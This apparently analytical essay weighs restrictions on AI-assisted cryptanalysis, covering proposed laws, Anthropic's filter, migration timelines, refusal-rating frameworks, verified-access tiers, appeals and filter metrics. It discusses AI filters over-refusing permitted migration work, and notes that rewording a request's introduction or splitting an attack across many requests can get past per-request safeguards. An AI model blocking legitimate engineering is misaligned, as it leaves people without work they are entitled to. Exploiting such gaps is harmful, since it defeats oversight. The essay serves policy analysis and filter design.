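Smith (2026), in *AI safety can't wait*, argues that AI is advancing faster than society's ability to keep people safe. *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, describes his demand for "legal limits" on the most dangerous capabilities. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, the proposed law would bar private companies from building AI applications designed to break encryption. It would also bar them from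 letting AI improve itself with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. Governments would test the most advanced models before release, and cloud companies would have to know which customers use AI models. Smith wants Congress to act in the first half of 2027.

Smith also told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory rather than at a company such as Microsoft. He was talking about AI in general, but such a move would also put much of the most capable code-breaking research under government control.

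His plan has two gaps on cryptography. A ban on applications "designed to break encryption" might not cover general-purpose models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which found the attack on HAWK. Microsoft would also exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from government testing so that smaller developers don't face rules they can't meet. Once such a model is public, its developer can't filter what people ask it. Testing before release would be the last chance to notice that an open-weight model had become good at cryptanalysis.

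### Repairs and replacements

Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but he thinks broad restrictions would be an "extraordinary own goal" because engineers would lose AI models' help just as they need to find and replace vulnerable systems.

Much of that work needs no new attack, and Anthropic's rule allows it. In those cases, the danger Grubbs describes comes from mistaken blocks, and a better filter would reduce that danger.

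Choosing a replacement is harder to separate from cryptanalysis. Organisations are moving to lattice methods, which have a shorter history than the ones they replace. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run, although the company's lattice attack isn't practical. If either has a serious weakness, organisations need to know before they finish moving to it, or they will have to migrate again. A customer who used Claude to look for that weakness would break Anthropic's rule.

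SIKE shows the value of early attacks. Researchers broke it while it was still a candidate for the post-quantum standards, and the same break ten years after adoption would have been disastrous.

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, wants researchers to use advanced AI on existing systems before real attackers do, and to have backup methods ready in case the current ones fail, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*. Both are hard without looking for new attacks. If AI companies restrict this research for all customers, only the companies themselves can do most of it with the best models, and they have reportedly paused at least some of that work.

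Grubbs also worries about universities. He expects cryptographers who have to go back to pen and paper to do little more than grumble at first. Later, some would move to Europe and others would join AI laboratories, where their research would be secret. Good students from abroad would study elsewhere.

These are predictions, and the one about Europe depends on the kind of restriction. Anthropic's filter applies to all customers, so a cryptographer who moved from Michigan to Paris would meet the same blocks. Moving could help if the restriction were a US clearance rule or a law that applied only to researchers in America. Grubbs is more convincing about the loss of people to secret work, because it would leave fewer independent experts to check what the laboratories and the NSA say. But a restriction of about a year wouldn't do much of this damage, because a doctorate takes longer than that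 and few professors would emigrate over a temporary inconvenience.

Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave consumers, companies and the government more exposed. One of his examples is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device whose keys the US government would have held. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious vulnerability in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan.

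Blaze's work is a good example of why governments need independent critics, but it doesn't settle what to do about elliptic curves. He found a flaw in a new system that the government was trying to persuade people to adopt, and they could decline to use it. Much of the internet already depends on elliptic curves and can't replace them overnight.

The same difficulty affects responsible disclosure, which Castro wants to preserve. Someone who finds an ordinary software bug tells the maker privately, allows weeks or months for a repair, and then publishes. Elliptic curves have no single maker, and the repair takes years. A cryptographer who followed the usual timetable would publish while most systems were still vulnerable. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. For a practical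 attack on a method this common, the wait might have to be much longer than researchers are used to.

### How far behind are the rivals?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wants discoveries to be published carefully but doesn't want research to slow down. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that neither national borders nor a handful of laboratories can contain mathematics, and that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. The article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made a similar point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

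Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts think research controls would hurt national security. The companies have an interest in opposing the controls, which would apply to them.

A temporary restriction can still be useful. Mowshowitz replies that governments can largely prevent this kind of mathematics in practice, and estimates that halting the three leading laboratories would gain between a few months and a year or two. Only a few companies now have models good enough to do the work, so the value of a restriction depends on whether the migration gets far enough along before others catch up.

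The estimates of the gap vary a lot. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects open-weight models from China to make the same cryptographic discoveries after six to nine months. Mowshowitz thinks it will be closer to twelve. The American laboratories knew of at least one weakness by October 2026, so it is possible to set these guesses beside the migration plans:

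| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Rivals reach the October level, if they are 90 days behind |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish migrating their own systems |
| April to July 2027 | Rivals reach it, if they are six to nine months behind |
| October 2027 | Rivals reach it, if they are a year behind |
| 2029 | Google's earlier target for its own migration |
| 2030 | Deadline for US federal agencies |

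The gap could be longer than the table suggests. The models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, so estimates based on public models may understate the American lead. A rival also has to spend time and money looking in the right place. But anyone who has read the news reports now knows there are weaknesses to find in elliptic curves, which makes the search more attractive.

On any of the estimates, rivals catch up more than a year before Google's earlier target and more than two years before the federal deadline. A pause at American companies could therefore protect organisations that migrate in the first year, but not slower ones.

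### How fast can migration go?

Organisations seem able to move faster than they had planned. According to Otto, an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought their own deadline forward, and plan to finish their critical systems even earlier.

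Those two companies have money and expert staff, so their progress is weak evidence of how fast a hospital or a water company can move. Chris Hickman, of the security company Keyfactor, told Otto that the work will be hardest for critical infrastructure and for organisations short of money or people. The purchasing rule also doesn't replace equipment already in use. In its advisory, the NSA tells owners to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about devices they can't patch.

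A rushed migration can introduce mistakes or leave the old method switched on. Richard Horne, who runs the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. US agencies said the recent advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat". If they are right, there is time to migrate carefully and less need for emergency limits on research.

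The danger keeps growing during a pause. As Mowshowitz points out, companies keep training better models, and these get better at cryptanalysis whether or not anyone asks them to. Someone who stole such a model could use it to look for attacks. When the laboratories resumed work, they might find several weaknesses in quick succession, with little warning. Until then, defenders would know less about which methods are likely to fail. One of Reuters' sources complained that the leading American companies are nearly at a standstill just when attention is on these weaknesses, and that Anthropic has already lost almost two months.

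Mowshowitz expects that if China found a practical attack first, it would spy quietly and avoid visible damage. This is plausible, since an obvious attack would prompt everyone to change methods. Outsiders might then not learn of the break for years, which is a strong reason for defenders to keep looking for attacks themselves.

### Can laboratories test attacks without releasing them?

If an AI company can look for attacks and keep its findings from the public, it can warn defenders without giving everyone the method. Anthropic has done this for a limited time at least twice. HAWK's designers heard about the attack on their scheme before the public did, and Knodel writes that the company shared its lattice findings privately in November before publishing them.

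The undisclosed weaknesses are a harder test because the secret has to last much longer. A laboratory may be able to keep an attack's method secret, but it is much less likely to hide the attack's existence. So far the methods don't appear to have leaked, but other information has. Rumours spread on social media in November, and the *New York Times* named elliptic curves only five days after the NSA's warning. The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply after the warning.

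Secrecy also makes the results hard to check. If the attack is practical, an outside cryptographer can test it by creating a new key pair, sending the laboratory only the public key and asking for the private one. A correct answer proves that the laboratory can break keys of that kind and reveals nothing about the method. But if the attack needs more computing power than anyone has yet spent on it, the laboratory could break only smaller keys, and someone would have to read the mathematics to judge whether the attack scales.

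The Cryptography Incident Review Group is the most obvious candidate for that job. Its members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, and Vaikuntanathan and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT. According to Wheatley, the group advises on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected and plan for failures. It became widely known at the end of November, when Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, shared its website during the rumours. Some people took this as a hint of a breakthrough, and Weis had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic.

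The group's assessment of the lattice papers was useful because it showed the public how experts outside Anthropic estimated the danger. But the group's role is advisory, and there is no public sign that it has examined the undisclosed weaknesses. A clearance rule could make such a review harder, because the reviewers might need clearances too.

Private testing with outside review seems workable for a year or two, but less plausible as a permanent arrangement, because more people learn a secret over time and someone else may find the same attack independently.

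### How long should a restriction last?

Most of the arguments for a restriction are temporary. Slow migration is a reason to restrict attacks on RSA and elliptic curves until organisations have replaced them, but there is little reason to continue afterwards. For encryption, the reason lasts somewhat longer because attackers could still decrypt traffic they recorded earlier. Publishing an attack is dangerous only while someone still depends on the method or on secrets it once protected. The lead over rivals may end first, perhaps within a year.

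Once the world has moved to ML-KEM, an attack on it could be just as damaging as an attack on elliptic curves would be today, because so many systems would share it. If that were the only consideration, it would justify a permanent ban on attacking whatever method is most popular. But people trust a method because of its record of failed attacks. A permanent ban would prevent customers from using the best tools to add to that record, which would get older while attackers' models improved.

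The timing is therefore different for old and new methods. Most engineers already know they should hurry to replace elliptic curves, and another attack would only confirm it. An attack on ML-KEM or ML-DSA could still change what they move to, but that change gets harder with each month of migration. It makes sense to keep customers from attacking the old methods for now, while getting trusted researchers to attack the new ones as soon as possible. Anthropic's rule applies to old and new methods in the same way.

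Public accounts of Anthropic's rule and the NSA's proposals include no end date. The limits on RSA and elliptic curves could lapse in 2030, with the federal migration deadline, unless someone can show why they are still needed. The limits on post-quantum methods need a much earlier review.

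## How can a restriction spare legitimate engineering?

A filter can spare most engineering if it restricts requests by what an answer would let somebody do, rather than by subject. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, reject topic bans for cybersecurity and propose rating each request on five properties. Any such filter will still make mistakes, so a provider also needs ways to limit the burden on the people they affect.

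### Five ratings in place of a topic

| Property | What it measures | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user means harm | Negligible; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The security expertise in the answer | Non-expert; expert with ten or more years' experience |
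| Defensive benefit | How much the answer would improve the security of the user or their organisation | Negligible; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people ask for this | Extremely rare; extremely common |

The researchers show how the first rating rises across four requests about one Python codebase. Scanning the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common security holes contributes a little. Writing a program to exploit those holes contributes meaningfully. Finding vulnerable targets online and running the program against them comes close to fully automating the attack.

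Contribution and complexity together indicate how much an answer improves an attacker's chances. Help with something that anyone could look up adds little, even if the subject sounds alarming. Benefit and frequency together indicate what defenders would lose from a refusal. Linder and colleagues count the harm from a single answer, because a few attacks do most of the damage, but they add up the benefit across all users. Refusing everyone who asks for help signing a cookie would therefore be a serious loss, even though a single refusal hardly matters.

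The ratings don't depend on users' stated purposes, which a filter can't verify. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request with one introduction but accepted the same request with another. A filter that ignored introductions would at least treat both requests the same way.

Most of the researchers worked at Irregular, an AI security company. Their experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests, rated them on a draft set of properties, and then looked for pairs with identical ratings that a sensible policy might treat differently. When they found such a pair, they added or redefined a property. They stopped when they found no more obvious counterexamples.

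Three standard classifications of attacks put a request for how to make software start automatically on a Windows computer in the same category as a request for how to do it on a Cisco Meraki network device. The experts rated the Windows request as less risky, simpler and much more common, since many ordinary programs start at login.

### Four cryptography requests

The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from Linder and colleagues, who did not rate these requests.

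| | Add signed cookies to a login page | Migrate login tokens to ML-DSA | Check a library for a known flaw | Find a new attack on AES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to an attack | None | None | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Risk | Negligible | Medium | Low | High |
| Complexity | Non-expert | Practitioner | Apprentice | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | Moderate | Significant | Moderate | Negligible |
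| Frequency | Quite common | Quite uncommon | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

The migration is rated medium risk because the rating assumes bad intent, and someone who can rewrite a login service could let themselves into any account. Checking a library is rated a minimal contribution because an attacker, who would also like to know which libraries are vulnerable, would still have to exploit the flaw.

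Under the framework, the provider decides how to combine the ratings. Linder and colleagues offer three example policies, all of which refuse a request with the ratings given here to the attack on AES. The policies produce different results for the migration, whose ratings match those the experts gave to a request for safer DNS settings, which included adding digital signatures to a domain's records. Two policies allow that request, but the strictest refuses it because the risk is above low. The researchers say the strictest policy would block many useful defensive requests. A provider could therefore drop its topic ban, adopt all five properties and still block a post-quantum migration by setting one threshold too low.

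Rarity is also a poor sign of bad intent when the work is a migration. Few engineers have replaced the signature method in a login system, but many will have to do so by 2030. A filter that relies on rarity will be most likely to flag this work just as organisations begin it. Linder and colleagues call rarity only a weak signal, and note that honest administrators do rare things too.

The "negligible" benefit rating for the AES attack is open to dispute. The framework measures benefit to the user or the user's organisation, and a new attack on AES would not by itself make either safer. But everyone else could learn from it that they need to change ciphers. That wider benefit is central to the case for public cryptanalysis, so a provider that adopted the framework unchanged would undervalue such research.

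Attacks on reduced-round ciphers pose negligible immediate risk, and their danger depends on later discoveries. The framework has no natural way to rate this kind of research because the experts designed it around practical attacks, such as stealing passwords or running malware.

### Where the ratings are weak

The experts disagreed over some requests. For example, they could not agree whether extracting data from `NTDS.dit`, the file in which a Windows network keeps its users' password hashes, took an apprentice's skill or a practitioner's. They had only minor disagreements about contribution, but called the frequency rating "highly subjective" because each expert based it on where they had worked. Linder and colleagues recommend averaging several people's ratings and using traffic data for frequency.

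The paper also leaves the automatic rating of requests to others. A filter that handles millions of sessions can't rely on an expert panel to rate each request, so somebody would have to train a classifier on the experts' ratings, and that classifier would make mistakes of its own. The paper illustrates the framework with examples but does not measure whether a filter built on it would block fewer honest users.

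Judging requests one at a time is a bigger problem, because an attacker can spread an attack over many requests that each contribute little. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, and conclude that their framework needs support from systems that examine a user's requests together.

Context can also show that an engineer's request is legitimate. "Forge a token with the wrong key and check that billing rejects it" looks suspicious on its own, but in the middle of a migration it is obviously a test. A filter that used the previous steps to work out the task, not just to count warning signs, could reasonably allow it.

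### Access for verified users

Providers can also ask who is making the request. Under tiered access, people who prove their identity and profession face fewer restrictions. Anthropic runs its Cyber Verification Program this way:

| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, a description of their security work, and secure logins | Two days |
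| Red Team Access | Organisations | Also background checks, stricter security, and proof of their testing work | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking reported vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised break-ins and exploit writing. Anthropic says nobody needs the programme for everyday secure development. That is the right principle, because engineers shouldn't have to upload a passport for routine work such as signing a cookie.

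Large firms will find the paperwork much easier. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and evidence of recent work such as a redacted report. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a consultant who repairs clients' login pages must apply again, which is meant to take about another week. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its rules that it also considers whether the laws an applicant is subject to create a risk that somebody could compel access, so an honest engineer could be rejected because of the country they work in.

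OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier, open to individuals, for work such as code review and incident response, and a Red tier for organisations that do advanced testing. A Blue user gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The looser setting is also off by default, so an approved engineer can forget to turn it on and conclude that approval made no difference.

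According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members must pass a government ID check and sign in with a physical security key. These checks make stolen accounts less useful to attackers, but they can also fail. OpenAI has admitted that a verification fault led it to remove some individuals' access and ask them to reapply. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification. The company also doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse, since a real security professional can have bad intentions.

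### When the rule covers verified users too

Anthropic's December rule prohibits the search for new attacks on common cryptography. The new safeguards apply to every customer, so no tier unlocks this research. The company already bans some other activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working).

Verification helps when the same action is fine for one person and criminal for another, such as breaking into a bank's computers, which is legal only with the bank's permission. Nobody can give that kind of permission for an attack on elliptic curves, because systems across the internet use them.

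But this reason applies to prohibited research, not to permitted work that a filter blocks by mistake. Suppose a volunteer who maintains a token library has Defense Access, and the filter blocks their ML-DSA code. They have already proved who they are, and a higher tier wouldn't help.

Anthropic could keep the same rule for everyone but use verification to adjust how strictly the filter applies it. The filter might block a request from an unknown account unless it looked clearly safe, but block one from the verified maintainer only if it looked clearly prohibited. Anthropic says it is already working on using "account trust signals" to reduce false positives in its safeguards generally, though it hasn't said how these will affect the cryptanalysis filter. The filter would miss a few more prohibited requests from verified users, but the company could at least identify those users afterwards.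 OpenAI does not appear to have said whether Daybreak approval affects its own cryptography safeguards.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

A provider can hand a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of stopping it, as Anthropic already does with some.

Restricting only the most capable models suits cryptography quite well, because the prohibited work is much harder than most of the permitted work. Almost any recent model can add a signed cookie in Django, while very few could find a new attack on AES. Tasks of intermediate difficulty are a problem, because a weaker model may get a migration to ML-DSA wrong. Design work and number theory would suffer more, since researchers want the best model for the same abilities that make the provider want to withhold it.

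The substitution must be visible. Anthropic's apps notify the user when another model replaces a Fable model. When an agent works unattended, the program running it should also record which model wrote each change, so that a reviewer knows which changes to check more closely. Today's strong model will also later become the fallback. If the company doesn't retest the fallback's skill at cryptanalysis each time it changes the model, it may pass prohibited requests to a model that can answer them.

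### Notices and appeals

The "cryptanalysis" label that Anthropic has promised should be much more useful than a generic refusal, which could have come from the security filter, the biology filter or the model itself.

A label still doesn't show what triggered the filter, which may be a file that the engineer never opened. A notice could at least show whether the trigger was in the user's own message or in a file or web page. More detail would help honest users, but it would also help attackers find the filter's boundary, so the provider can't explain every decision fully.

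An appeal can correct a mistaken block, which a notice alone doesn't do. For cryptanalysis blocks, Anthropic has so far named only the `/feedback` command in Claude Code. It offered more options for Fable 5 in June. A company message reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* also lists a thumbs-down button in the app and an appeal form for developers. Anthropic said these reports would help it tune its filters. Tuning helps engineers who come later, but it leaves the person who reported the mistake with unfinished work.

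OpenAI asks approved users to send Support the exact error, the request ID and a short description of the task, and tells them to leave out secrets and private keys. That can be difficult with cryptographic code, because the file that triggered the block may contain the keys. A useful appeal would also need a deadline for the decision. Someone writing a new feature can wait two days, but someone whose agent has stopped halfway through replacing a signing key can't. Fast human review is expensive, so a provider might reserve it for customers with work in progress on live systems.

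Reports do lead to changes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology filter so broad that it caught requests that were almost certainly benign, and later narrowed it. Until then, biologists had to work without the model's full help. Companies facing a deadline to replace elliptic curves have less time to wait for a filter to improve.

### Reviewing afterwards

Some requests are safe enough to answer immediately and check later. A provider can record them, look for patterns across an account and suspend people who break the rules. Anthropic already monitors usage this way, and tells customers that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

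Later review doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and it lets a reviewer see a whole project, including pieces that looked harmless separately. It fits the migration well because a reviewer can clear a suspicious-looking token test days after an agent writes it, without the engineer noticing.

Reviewing conversations afterwards works badly for the attack on AES, because suspending the account on Thursday would not take back an attack that the user received on Monday. Review also requires the provider to keep conversations, and some companies will not accept that for code that handles customers' data or keys. The provider could sensibly stop clear attempts at new cryptanalysis immediately and leave doubtful engineering requests for review. If a prohibited project took as long as the one on HAWK, a fairly quick review could still interrupt it before it produced anything.

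### What providers should publish

Outsiders can't judge any of these measures without numbers. Anthropic's 0.006% forecast covers all Opus sessions, so it is a poor guide to the ones that involve cryptography.

A better figure would be the share of permitted sessions that the filter blocks among people who work with cryptography, with separate rates for application developers, library maintainers and researchers. To estimate it, the provider could have engineers and cryptographers review a random sample of blocked sessions to decide how many were permitted, then compare that with the number of permitted sessions in each group. The provider should also count sessions switched to a weaker model, and repeat the estimate for each model that has the filter.

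Real traffic is private, so providers should also publish a test set of routine tasks that anyone can run, such as signing cookies or switching token signatures to ML-DSA. The provider could hold back some tasks to check that it hadn't just trained its filter to pass the published ones.

A tester would need to run about 50,000 independent tasks, with none blocked, to show with 95% confidence that a filter blocks fewer than 0.006% of legitimate engineering tasks. A few thousand would be enough to reveal the kind of failure that engineers would notice every month.

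The number of prohibited requests that the filter misses matters as much as its false-positive rate, because a company could eliminate false positives by switching the filter off. Testing for misses is delicate, since a good set of prohibited requests is also a list of promising research ideas. Testers could start with attacks that are already public, such as the July results on seven-round AES, and check whether the filter would have stopped the work that led to them. They could keep harder examples confidential and publish only the totals. Cryptographers from outside the company should run these tests, because telling a new attack from an old one requires their expertise and the company benefits if both numbers look good.
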